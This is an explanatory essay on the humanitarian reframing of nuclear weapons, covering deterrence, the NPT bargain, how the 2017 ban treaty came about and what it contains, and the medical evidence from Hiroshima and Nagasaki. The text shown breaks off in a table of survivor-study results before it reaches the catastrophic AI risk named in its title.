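# The humanitarian reframing of nuclear weapons, the 2017 ban treaty, and whether the approach could work for catastrophic AI risk

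## Deterrence, disarmament and what the ban treaty says

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans its members from making, owning, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Governments adopted it at the United Nations on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters it was the first legally binding instrument to prohibit the weapons comprehensively, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

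The treaty came out of the humanitarian initiative, a diplomatic effort that ran from 2010 to 2017. Its organisers wanted disarmament talks to start from the injuries a nuclear explosion causes. For decades the talks had started from the balance of forces between the powers.

### Deterrence and the umbrella

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would cost the attacker more than it could gain. Suppose country A wants a border province of country B and values the province at 10 on some scale. B has nuclear weapons, and A reckons that the loss of its own capital would cost it 1,000. Write p for the chance, in A's eyes, that B would really retaliate. A stays at home as long as

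p × 1,000 > 10,

which is to say, as long as it thinks retaliation more than 1% likely. With conventional weapons the cost to A might be only 20, and then A would have to think retaliation more likely than not. The numbers are invented, but they show why supporters of deterrence believe that nuclear weapons keep the peace even when the threat behind them is a little hard to believe. They also show what strategists spend their time on. "Credibility" is their word for p. They call a situation "stable" when neither side could gain by striking first, which depends on whether each side's weapons would survive a surprise attack.

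Under extended deterrence, B also promises to retaliate if A attacks country C, an "umbrella state" with no nuclear weapons of its own. Here p is lower, because A knows that a strike on C's behalf would expose B's own cities to retaliation. Allies try to raise p again by holding joint exercises, stationing B's troops in C and, in a few cases, keeping B's nuclear weapons there too. NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan rely on the United States in this way, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a yearly audit by Norwegian People's Aid and the Federation of American Scientists, counts 33 umbrella states, according to Daily Sabah's *Monitors warn end of nuclear disarmament era amid global buildup*.

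The inequality describes an attacker who decides by calculation, and it has no term for a false radar warning, a misread exercise or a launch that nobody ordered. Much of the dispute over the ban is about how much that omission matters.

### The bargain of 1968

Most governments still treat the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as the centre of nuclear diplomacy. Almost every country belongs to it; The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* lists Israel, India and Pakistan among the exceptions. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire one. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and the commitment in Article VI, under which all parties undertake to pursue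 negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The United Nations' *Opening of Eleventh Review Conference of Parties to Treaty on Non-Proliferation* describes the NPT as the only binding multilateral commitment to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states.

Under this bargain, a country without nuclear weapons has a precise duty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check whether it complies. But Article VI sets no deadline or numerical target for disarmament and provides for no inspections, so a nuclear-weapon state can claim for decades that it is complying. The International Court of Justice interpreted the duty more strongly in 1996, advising that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. The TPNW's preamble repeats that wording.

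By 2010 many non-nuclear governments thought the nuclear-weapon states had stopped keeping their side of the NPT bargain. The non-nuclear governments had given up their best leverage in 1995, when the treaty's initial term was running out. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, recounts that the parties had to choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for a fixed period. They chose the indefinite extension, and so gave up the option of letting the treaty lapse if disarmament stalled. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed to a list of practical steps. Ten years later the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests had still not entered into force, and talks on ending the production of bomb material had not begun.

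The nuclear-weapon states replied, with some justification, that stockpiles had fallen far below the Cold War peak of more than 70,000 warheads. But a government can halve its arsenal without intending to eliminate it, and these states were modernising the weapons they kept. In *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, the Arms Control Association lists frustration over these unkept disarmament commitments as one cause of the ban, along with renewed attention to the weapons' effects and a rising risk of their use.

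### One explosion, two descriptions

A frame is a description of an issue that determines which facts, experts and questions count. For example, a single warhead exploding over a port city with a naval base could be framed in different ways.

A strategist starts with the base, asking whether the strike destroyed the submarines at the pier and how many were at sea. The strategist then asks whether the attacker holds enough in reserve to discourage retaliation, whether the stricken country's other allies will still believe in their guarantees, and whether the other side now has a reason to fire before it loses more. This account includes the city's residents as the cost on the left-hand side of the inequality.

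After a nuclear attack on a city, any hospital still standing would receive people with burns over much of the body, who would need fluids, sterile dressings, repeated operations and a bed for weeks. Even rich countries have only enough specialised burn beds for an ordinary year, and one city's casualties would fill them many times over. Many of the nurses would be dead. Some people who had looked unhurt would begin to vomit. Over the following days and weeks they would bleed and catch infections, because radiation had destroyed their bone marrow. Ambulances from the next town would wait outside until someone had measured the fallout. According to the Monitor, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed 140,000 people.

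Both accounts can be accurate in every detail, but they differ in who can take part in the discussion. The strategist's questions belong to officials with security clearances in a handful of capitals, and a delegate from Costa Rica or Kiribati has little to add. Anyone may ask who would treat the burned, and a country downwind has an obvious interest in the answer. Reframing means replacing one such description with another. *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), the treaty's entry on the Swedish law site lagen.nu, describes how a range of states set out informally to "reframe the debate on nuclear weapons".

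There was some reason to expect this to work. In *Activists Beyond Borders*, a 1998 study of campaigns that cross national frontiers, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink hypothesised that such campaigns succeed most readily on issues of bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain shows who is responsible. One of their cases is the international women's movement. According to the notes on the book at adambrown.info, campaigns on suffrage, discrimination and equality had drawn limited attention, and the networks grew quickly once activists took up violence against women as a human rights issue. Keck and Sikkink suggest that concern about bodily harm may be instinctive and common to all cultures, but this is a guess. The hypothesis as a whole generalises from case studies, so it can indicate where campaigns have an easier time but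 cannot predict whether a particular one will win.

Nuclear weapons fit the hypothesis only in part. A detonation causes extreme bodily harm, and the causal chain from the detonation to a burned child is very short. The chain from possession to a burned child has an extra link, because possession must first lead to a detonation, and proponents of deterrence argue that possession prevents one. A campaign against owning the weapons has to address that argument.

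### The template: landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners and diplomats had a model in two earlier bans, the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 convention against cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets, some of which lie unexploded for years). Both efforts began with the people the weapons had maimed, and survivors addressed the diplomats. Both treaties rest on a simple prohibition, without quotas or permitted types, although the cluster convention defines its weapon with some care. In each case, a group of willing governments left forums where any one state could block a decision and wrote the treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Hall et al., reviewing research on transnational advocacy, cite a 1998 study by Price on the power of activist networks in weapons control.

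On this view, a treaty can matter even without a weapon's main users, because it can stigmatize the weapon, so that a state loses reputation and support by having or using it. The model is poison gas. Governments that have chemical weapons today tend to deny it, and none boasts that they guarantee peace. Vindobona's *Five Years of the Nuclear Weapons Ban* (2026), an article on Austria's part in the treaty, says the TPNW put nuclear weapons on a par with chemical and biological ones in international law. The comparison somewhat overstates the TPNW's standing, since the two largest owners of chemical weapons, the United States and Russia, were members of the chemical weapons ban within its first year. The Arms Control Association, which is sympathetic to the TPNW, claims less: that the treaty will not eliminate any weapons by itself but can help to delegitimize them.

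### What the treaty says

The preamble to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) opens with the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. It then addresses the risk of detonation by "accident, miscalculation or design", which the deterrence inequality omits. It names the *hibakusha*, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, along with people harmed by nuclear tests. It also expresses concern at the "slow pace" of disarmament and calls the NPT the cornerstone of the disarmament and non-proliferation system.

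Article 1 contains the prohibitions. Each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- transfer them to anyone, or receive them or control over them;
- use them or threaten to use them;
- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids, or seek or receive such help;
- allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on its territory.

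Countries like Austria and Mexico had already promised in the NPT not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. For them, the new obligations are in the last three lines, which bear directly on deterrence. Deterrence consists of a standing threat to retaliate, which Article 1 forbids. The ban on stationing would require a country that hosts an ally's bombs to send them back. The clause on assistance reaches furthest, because a government that asks an ally to keep nuclear weapons ready on its behalf is arguably encouraging a forbidden act. The treaty does not mention alliances or define "encourage", so readers have to interpret it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) publishes its own interpretation of each prohibition and grades all states against it, including non-members. The treaty has no separate clause on financing or on transit through a member's waters.

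Article 4 gives nuclear-armed states two ways to join. Under "destroy and join", as the Arms Control Association calls it, the state dismantles its programme before becoming a member, and an international authority verifies that the elimination is irreversible. Under "join and destroy", the state becomes a member while still armed. It must immediately take its weapons off operational status and, within 60 days, submit a binding, time-limited plan for destroying them. It negotiates the plan with the international authority, and the next meeting of the members must approve it. Either way, the state must also conclude an agreement with the IAEA to show that it is not diverting nuclear material and has no hidden stocks. A country that hosts another's weapons must have them removed promptly and declare that it has done so.

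According to *Treaty overview*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the drafters left the deadlines to the members' first meeting, held in Vienna in June 2022. The members gave an armed state that joins up to ten years to destroy its weapons, and a host state 90 days to remove an ally's. The drafters also left open who the "competent international authority" would be. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, so there was nobody to negotiate inspections with, but the gap remains. Neither deadline applies to South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, because it finished before the cut-off date of 7 July 2017 and only had to declare that it once had them.

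Articles 6 and 7 deal with people already harmed. Article 6 requires each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims of nuclear use or testing under its jurisdiction, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. The first duty therefore falls on the country where the victims live, which often never had nuclear weapons. Under Article 7, members "in a position to do so" must help affected members with money, equipment and expertise, and must assist victims. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons also has a responsibility to assist affected members, but no such state has joined. Democracy Now! interviewed Karina Lester, whose father lost his sight because of the British nuclear tests in South Australia in 1953. Neither Britain nor Australia has joined the treaty, so neither has any obligation to her family under it.

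Article 12 obliges each member to encourage the remaining states to join, "with the goal of universal adherence". The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that lobbied for the treaty, explains in *about the treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons* that the TPNW binds only the nations that join it. The treaty's legal reach can therefore grow only by recruitment, which is why Article 12 matters. Members may not use reservations to exempt themselves from particular articles. They may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but a state that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war is over.

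### Who has joined

The treaty had 75 states parties and 26 further signatories when its first Review Conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to a UN News Service report carried by allAfrica (2026). The president of the UN General Assembly called this a majority of the world's countries, which is correct if signatories are included. Together the two groups make up 101 states, or 51% of the 197 counted by the Monitor (the 193 UN members, the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue). But signing only indicates an intention to join, and the treaty's obligations bind only the 75 states parties, or 38% of the total.

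The treaty has grown slowly. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* listed 73 parties in February 2025, and the treaty gained two more in the following 21 months. Parties and signatories together came to more than half of all states during 2025 and numbered 99 at the end of that year, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *nuclear ban treaty crosses majority threshold* (2025) reported that Ghana, a signatory since 2017, had promised in March 2025 to ratify, and that Kyrgyzstan had announced in April that it would join.

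According to the Monitor's statement in Daily Sabah, 47 countries actively oppose the treaty, three-quarters of them in Europe. That leaves about fifty states that have neither joined the treaty nor opposed it, and these are the most likely recruits under Article 12.

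## From a clause in 2010 to a treaty in 2017, and what drove it

*The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018) traces the campaign that ended with 122 votes for the TPNW to a few informal lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked together on the cluster munitions ban. They had come to believe that no technical proposal or diplomatic trade would restart disarmament while governments regarded nuclear weapons as legitimate, or even prestigious, so they decided to try to change that view first.

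### A clause that everyone had accepted

On 20 April 2010, Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked diplomats in Geneva to treat nuclear weapons as a humanitarian issue rather than one of military doctrine and power politics. He also called for a treaty to eliminate them, as a way for states to meet their existing obligations.

The NPT parties met the following month for their five-yearly review. Switzerland and the ICRC lobbied for humanitarian language, with help from Austria, Mexico and Norway. In the final document the parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". France objected for some time before giving way. Susan Burk, who led the American delegation, recalled in an interview for *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) that the wording caused consternation in parts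 of her government until its lawyers adjusted it.

The clause imposed no new duty. But the parties adopted the document by consensus, so the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed in writing that any use of nuclear weapons, including their own, would be catastrophic. Diplomats could now raise the subject anywhere by quoting a text that no party had opposed. Ritchie and Egeland call this political cover for more radical proposals.

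In November 2011 the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which includes the national societies, went further. It stressed that nobody had the capacity to help the victims of a nuclear detonation, and called on all states to negotiate a treaty to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons (Borrie, *Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens*). Governments could easily dismiss that demand from peace groups, but it was harder to dismiss from the organisation they would ask for help after a detonation.

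Joint statements gathered governments behind the clause. Switzerland read out the first in May 2012 on behalf of 16 states, and another that October on behalf of 34. By October 2014, New Zealand was speaking for 155. Joining required very little of a government, and the organisers could show each new total to governments that had not joined. The first statement said that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances". That wording is awkward for an umbrella state, because its defence depends on an ally being willing to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances.

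### Three conferences in 22 months

Norway, a NATO member, invited governments to Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, limited the meeting to the effects of a detonation and excluded treaty proposals. India and Pakistan attended, but the five nuclear-weapon states stayed away and said in a joint statement that the conference would divert attention from practical steps. Eide concluded that the world could not cope with the emergency a detonation would cause, that experts already understood the immediate and long-term effects, and that those effects would cross borders. He also claimed at the end that nuclear disarmament was now everybody's legitimate concern.

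Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014, and 148 states came. Several could see that the discussion was moving toward a ban. Germany's delegate said that nuclear weapons, unlike landmines, had helped to prevent war in Europe, and that pressing ahead without the nuclear-armed states might damage the NPT. The Dutch delegate doubted that a ban by itself would eliminate any weapons. The chair, Mexico's vice minister Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, nevertheless called for a legally binding instrument to ban them in his chair's summary, which did not need the states' agreement. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat responsible for the third conference, writes in his history of the treaty that he had not expected this. Governments had been able to attend simply to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons, but after Nayarit their presence also looked like a position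 on a ban.

Austria's conference, in Vienna on 8 and 9 December 2014, drew 158 states. The United States and Britain sent official delegations for the first time, China sent a non-governmental representative, and France and Russia sent nobody. The Holy See used the conference to reject nuclear deterrence more firmly than earlier popes had. The American delegation delivered its national statement straight after the testimony of people harmed by nuclear tests, instead of waiting for the session set aside for governments. Adam Scheinman, the American ambassador, called this a miscommunication, but many in the room took it for indifference.

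At the end Austria's deputy foreign minister read out a pledge to pursue "effective measures to fill the legal gap" on prohibition and elimination. The gap was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear ones. The International Court of Justice had also declined in 1996 to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the pledge as a thinly veiled call for a ban treaty. Other governments endorsed it, and it became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. It had 108 supporters by June 2015 and 114 in Williams's count. The wording probably helped, because "effective measures" comes from Article VI of the NPT, so a government could sign up and claim to be only carrying out that treaty.

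### From the conferences to the General Assembly

At their next review conference, in spring 2015, the NPT parties failed to agree on a final document. The immediate cause was a dispute about a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, which led the United States, Britain and Canada to reject the draft. Many ban supporters disliked the draft's disarmament passages anyway. It had recommended a UN working group on disarmament, and Scheinman had tried to ensure that the group would decide by consensus. After the draft failed, ban supporters took the idea to the General Assembly, which voted 138 to 12, with 34 abstentions, to create a group that could decide by majority.

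The group met in February, May and August 2016. Drawing on a Brazilian paper, its members decided to seek a prohibition first and leave elimination and verification for later. This made a treaty possible without the nuclear-armed states, since only they had the technical knowledge that verification would require. The group recommended holding negotiations in 2017, although Australia and other American allies objected.

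In October 2016 the First Committee, where the General Assembly handles disarmament, voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open talks on a ban treaty. Earlier that month the United States had sent its NATO allies a paper strongly encouraging them to vote no. For four years, until this vote, governments had been able to support the humanitarian statements without saying whether they wanted a ban.

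Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided over two negotiating sessions in New York, one lasting a week in March 2017 and the other just over three weeks in June and July. Mukhatzhanova notes that the short schedule, the lack of preparatory meetings and the absence of several states with long experience in the field affected the process and substance of the talks. According to Hiroshima for Peace, most of the 50 or more states that had opposed the negotiations or abstained stayed out of them. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

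### Facts, doctors and a forum without a veto

The organisers confined the conferences to facts for practical reasons. Kmentt has acknowledged that opponents would find a factual discussion harder to criticise. Borrie draws a deeper reason from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Anyone who argues about a weapon's military value has to rely on what its owners choose to reveal, but outsiders can study its effects without the owners' help.

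Borrie's comparison of two attempts to ban cluster munitions shows what this can achieve. Governments proposed a ban in 1974, when the concern was injury to soldiers, but it failed partly for lack of data. By the 2000s, health workers and mine clearers had documented what unexploded bomblets did to civilians after wars ended. Campaigners could then test manufacturers' and armies' claims about reliability against the number of duds in the fields. Each finding raised questions that led to more research. States that thought of themselves as humanitarian found it hard to keep defending the weapon.

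The choice of subject determined who the experts were. Doctors and relief agencies knew best whether anyone could treat the survivors, and the agencies were describing their own limits when they told the conferences that they could not respond.

The method has a weakness when applied to nuclear weapons. Researchers had shown that cluster munitions failed more often than their users claimed, but nobody had claimed that nuclear weapons did little harm. Elaine Bunn, a former Pentagon official, recalled that opponents of attending Oslo said there was nothing new to learn, because everyone knew the effects would be horrific. A supporter of deterrence, who thinks that possessing nuclear weapons prevents their use, could accept every finding presented in Oslo without changing position. The factual agenda was therefore well suited to bringing many states together, but less suited to persuading the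 nuclear-armed ones.

The last design choice was the forum. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the usual place for negotiating such treaties, works by consensus and had been deadlocked for years. Borrie points out that if the problem comes from the conduct of certain states, those states will object to a rule against it, and under consensus one objection is enough to block it. Like the landmine and cluster munition campaigners, the nuclear organisers began with their own conferences, but they then moved to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and a majority can decide. Ritchie and Egeland consider this move pivotal because it gave the ban the authority of the UN, which nuclear-armed states also invoke.

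The drawback was that a nuclear-armed state that joined the talks would have been heavily outvoted, and American officials told Williams that the deck seemed stacked against them. The organisers also valued speed. The leading states in the cluster munitions talks had feared that a long process would exhaust their money and political attention, and they finished in 15 months. The nuclear negotiators worked under similar pressure, which is one reason they left so much of the verification system for later.

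### How ICAN worked

ICAN started in Melbourne in 2007 with a more ambitious goal. In August 2010 its strategy was to promote a nuclear weapons convention, a comprehensive treaty governing the destruction of every arsenal, which the nuclear-armed states would have to help write. It later settled on a plain ban as an interim step. Much of the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of mostly developing countries that had long favoured the larger treaty, also came to accept this. ICAN then had a single demand to make of non-nuclear governments, which they could meet by themselves.

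Norway supplied much of the early money. In 2012 ICAN was still a fairly small campaign. The Norwegian government helped it run an office in Geneva and made it the official civil society partner of the Oslo conference. Norway also funded several years of research on the humanitarian approach at UNIDIR and the International Law and Policy Institute, a think tank in Oslo. A right-wing coalition took office in autumn 2013 and ended ICAN's grant, after which donors included Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and the Holy See.

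Ten organisations made up the steering group, including International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and Zambian Healthworkers for Social Responsibility. Several hundred partner groups in more than 100 countries could lobby their own governments in their own languages. In the Netherlands, campaigners collected 40,000 signatures, and parliament told a reluctant government to attend the 2017 negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, but it voted against the treaty because the text was incompatible with its NATO obligations.

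Small delegations needed a different kind of help, because a mission with one or two diplomats for the whole UN agenda cannot follow every disarmament meeting or draft treaty language from scratch. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation on the steering group, published a regular bulletin on the First Committee that many diplomats read. ICAN submitted two working papers to the 2017 negotiations, and its members and partners submitted about 18 more. Delegates from small states could take arguments and wording from these papers and ask the groups that submitted them for a briefing.

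The campaign also worked closely with the states at the centre of the initiative, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, and they influenced each other. Kmentt credits ICAN with pushing the Vienna conference towards a ban, and civil society more generally with convincing governments that existing approaches would not work. Campaigners also put pressure on umbrella states. Wildfire, a satirical group, called them "weasel states" and brought a mechanical weasel to the 2016 working group.

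ICAN publicly presented the campaign as a rebellion, with posts about joining "the resistance" and pictures of Princess Leia from *Star Wars*. Ritchie and Egeland see this as a technique that encouraged diplomats from small countries to think of themselves as participants with a right to act, and prepared them for pressure from the major powers. According to the same study, the movement typically excluded civil society voices sceptical of a ban, so it was less open internally than its language suggested.

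### How much the reframing explains

The political scientists Keck and Sikkink model campaigns of this kind as cross-border networks of activists, officials and experts who share a principle. These networks circulate information that governments lack or ignore, and they embarrass governments that resist. If the model fits the TPNW, the network changed how states saw nuclear weapons, and the treaty followed.

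Borrie, Spies and Wan think the case shows the limits of such models as well as their uses. They ask how much the reframing contributed to the treaty, give the UN and the Red Cross a role alongside ICAN, and identify points on which researchers still need better evidence and theory. The early history they document fits poorly with the usual picture of activists winning over governments. Switzerland paid for a 2010 study on delegitimizing nuclear weapons. In September 2011 the International Law and Policy Institute brought together experts in the English village of Amersham, several of whom later helped instigate the conferences. Kurosawa (2018), in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, credits collaboration between civil society and non-nuclear states. That explanation fits these facts but leaves open which side led.

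The numbers suggest another limit. Support fell as the commitment became more serious.

| What governments did | When | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a humanitarian statement | October 2014 | 155 |
| Voted to create the working group | Late 2015 | 138 |
| Voted to open negotiations | October 2016 | 123 |
| Voted for the treaty text | July 2017 | 122 |
| Had become parties | November 2026 | 75 |

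Around thirty governments endorsed the humanitarian statement but did not vote for negotiations. Norway and Denmark are the most telling cases. Both are NATO members and were among the original 16 endorsers in 2012, yet neither took part in the negotiations, although Norway had hosted the first conference and paid for much of the campaign. Norway's change of government partly explains its absence. Still, if accepting the humanitarian frame were enough to make a state support a ban, both countries should have been among the first to support one.

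It is also unclear how many of the 123 states changed their position because of the humanitarian framing. Malaysia had sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention every year since 1996, and it had always passed by a wide margin. Many of the governments that voted yes in 2016 had presumably wanted prohibition for two decades. The change seems to have been in their willingness to write the treaty without the nuclear-armed states.

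Ritchie and Egeland offer a motive that fits this pattern. They see the ban as resistance by weaker states to a hierarchy in which five countries hold both special status under the NPT and the permanent seats on the Security Council. Weaker states could not coerce the five, but they could change what counted as common sense about nuclear weapons and then use the UN's authority to put the new view into law. Ritchie and Egeland do regard the movement as a transnational advocacy network, so their account partly explains why the network formed. But they treat the humanitarian language as a means of resisting that hierarchy. It was inclusive and seemed politically unthreatening, so aid agencies and conservative religious bodies could support it, and nuclear-armed states could not easily reject it. On this reading, the treaty was meant to record a refusal to accept the privileges of the nuclear-armed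 states, so their expected absence was not a defect.

Many diplomats talked this way. South Africa's delegation to the 2015 NPT review called for an end to "nuclear apartheid", and the Jamaican diplomat Shorna-Kay Richards said the initiative had shown non-nuclear states that they had agency. But speeches and campaign posts are weak evidence of motive because, as Ritchie and Egeland recognise, they are written to rally support. The hierarchy also dates from 1968, so resentment of it may explain why a majority was available, but it cannot explain why that majority acted in 2017 rather than 1997. Explaining the timing requires something newer, such as the cluster munitions precedent, Norwegian money, the humanitarian frame or the failed review of 2015.

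### Was there a boycott?

Supporters' histories usually say that the nuclear-weapon states boycotted the process. Williams, who directs a nuclear policy programme at a Washington think tank and attended the three conferences, asked officials of the Obama and first Trump administrations about this, mostly in interviews in 2024. The officials rejected the word "boycott", saying that "nobody cared enough" to organise one and that the five states did not coordinate.

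By their account, the United States skipped Oslo largely because American officials could not work out what the conference was for. Before Nayarit, the State Department offered to send an expert on responding to a nuclear incident, but Mexico issued the agenda without settling the matter, and the Americans did not attend. Rose Gottemoeller, the senior State Department official for arms control, then pressed for the United States to attend the Vienna conference. Austrian officials assured the Americans that the conference was a factual exercise, but it ended with the pledge. One former White House official remembered asking a leader of the ban movement what more the United States could do on disarmament, and being told that the leader was not interested in it doing more.

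Williams concludes that the organisers deliberately kept the nuclear-weapon states at a distance. She identifies Nayarit as the turning point, where a factual exercise that could have included those states became a campaign for a ban. She considers this a missed opportunity.

Some of the evidence she reports suggests that the five did coordinate, at least for Oslo. They explained their absence in a joint statement, and Borrie and colleagues report that the five also delivered a joint démarche, or formal diplomatic message, to the Norwegian foreign ministry. Emails released under Britain's freedom of information law suggested that the British government had planned to attend but changed its mind for the sake of unity among the five. When the United States considered going to Nayarit, some of the others were "outraged", Russia especially. The coordination had broken down by Vienna, which two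 of the five attended. By 2016 American officials were working to keep allies out of the treaty talks, and they measured success by whether the allies stayed out.

The interviewees were also describing events from a decade earlier and had an interest in appearing reasonable, and the account of the Nayarit agenda comes from the American side. Kmentt and other supporters have the opposite interest. Still, the interviews establish fairly well that senior people in Washington paid the initiative little attention, which is hard to reconcile with determined obstruction from the start.

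At Nayarit, the host government openly adopted the goal of a ban. The goal was older, since the Red Cross had asked for a treaty in 2011, and Ritchie and Egeland write that many supporters had intended one all along. They date the real momentum towards negotiations to the collapse of the 2015 review, which gave ban supporters a grievance and a reason to go to the General Assembly.

### What would settle it

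Foreign ministry archives in Oslo, Mexico City and Vienna could show whether officials planned a ban from the beginning. If they did, the factual agenda was mainly a tactic. If the files show officials changing their minds after hearing the evidence, the reframing deserves more of the credit for the treaty. Kmentt's surprise at the Nayarit summary counts slightly against an early plan, since he would have been among those who knew about it.

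Researchers could now use voting records and attendance lists to test whether the reframing persuaded governments. They could compare two states that voted alike on Malaysia's resolution and had similar alliances, but only one of which sent a delegation to Oslo and Nayarit. If the reframing was persuasive, the state that attended should have supported a ban earlier or more firmly. If resistance to the hierarchy was the main cause, old votes and membership of the Non-Aligned Movement should predict the 2016 result, and attendance should add little. Even if the state that attended did show more support, that might not be evidence of persuasion, because governments that already favoured a ban had more reason to attend.

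The dispute about the boycott depends on narrower records: the messages between the five governments before Oslo, and Mexico's side of the exchange about the American expert. Even complete records could not show what the United States would have done if the conferences had remained factual. Its offer of an expert and its presence at Vienna suggest that it would have kept attending, but they do not indicate whether it would have changed its policy.

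## What survivors and doctors put before diplomats

Most of the medical evidence that diplomats heard at Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna came from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States exploded a uranium bomb over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb over Nagasaki on 9 August. Nobody has attacked a city with a nuclear weapon since, so there is no other direct evidence of what such an attack does to a city's people.

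### Heat, blast and radiation

The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 16,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb as much as 21,000. Many of today's warheads would release as much as 100,000 tonnes or more. According to the Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014), half of the 1945 bombs' energy went into blast, 35% into heat and 15% into radiation. The foundation, which the Japanese and American governments fund, runs the long-term studies of the survivors.

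The heat arrived first. A third of a second after the explosion, the fireball's surface was about 7,000°C, and the ground beneath it reached 3,000 to 4,000°C. The heat burned bare skin up to 3.5 km away in Hiroshima and 4 km away in Nagasaki, and killed people in the open within about 1.2 km. The foundation attributes 20 to 30% of the deaths to these burns.

The blast took two seconds to travel the first kilometre. Near the hypocentre, the point on the ground directly below the explosion, the wind blew at about 280 metres per second, roughly three times as fast as in the worst hurricanes. It wrecked wooden houses within 2 km and brought down many concrete buildings within 500 metres. Fires then spread through the wreckage, where many people lay trapped.

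Neutrons and gamma rays reached people within the first minute. Doctors measure the dose, the energy that each kilogram of tissue absorbs, in grays (Gy). Radiation does the most harm to cells that divide quickly, such as those in the gut, the bone marrow and the roots of the hair. A very high dose destroys the lining of the gut and kills within 10 to 20 days. A somewhat lower dose destroys the marrow and kills within a month or two, and these deaths peaked about a month after the bombings.

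Fallout is the least certain part of the account. Both bombs exploded at least 500 metres up, which produces much less local fallout than an explosion at ground level, but some radioactive material fell in the sooty "black rain". The foundation excludes fallout from its dose estimates. Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman (2025), in *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*, defend the exclusion by arguing that the doses were small. They cite 99 soldiers who did relief work in Hiroshima from 7 to 13 August and received about 13 millisieverts on average, comparable to a hospital CT scan.

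Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025) reply in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk* that nobody has yet estimated this exposure reliably. They compared cancer deaths among 43,056 Hiroshima survivors by distance and direction from the hypocentre. Direction matters because the initial radiation spread about equally on every side, while the wind carried fallout one way.

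### The dead of 1945 and the cancers that followed

Hiroshima puts its dead at about 140,000 by the end of 1945, and Nagasaki at about 74,000. The foundation's booklet gives "more than" 110,000 and 70,000. Published estimates range from 90,000 to 166,000 for Hiroshima and from 60,000 to 80,000 for Nagasaki, with roughly half of the deaths on the first day. The physician whose memoir appears in the UCLA Asian American Studies Center's *Children of the Atomic Bomb* thought the chaos had made orderly counting impossible. Soldiers, conscripted workers and evacuees had also been moving in and out of both cities, which made the dead harder to count.

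The evidence for the later deaths is much better. Researchers used Japan's 1950 census to find survivors and assembled a group of 120,321 people, including some who had been out of town. They estimated each survivor's dose from the person's location, the walls in the way and the direction the person was facing. Doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other cancer, so the researchers compare people who received high doses with similar people who received almost none. They estimate the bomb's effect from the excess deaths that increase with dose.

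| Outcome in the survivor study | Total | Estimated number due to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia cases, 1950–2001, excluding people with almost no dose | 192 | 94 |
| Deaths from solid cancers, 1950–2003 | 10,929 | 527 |
| Deaths from most other diseases, 1950–2003 | 35,685 | 353 |

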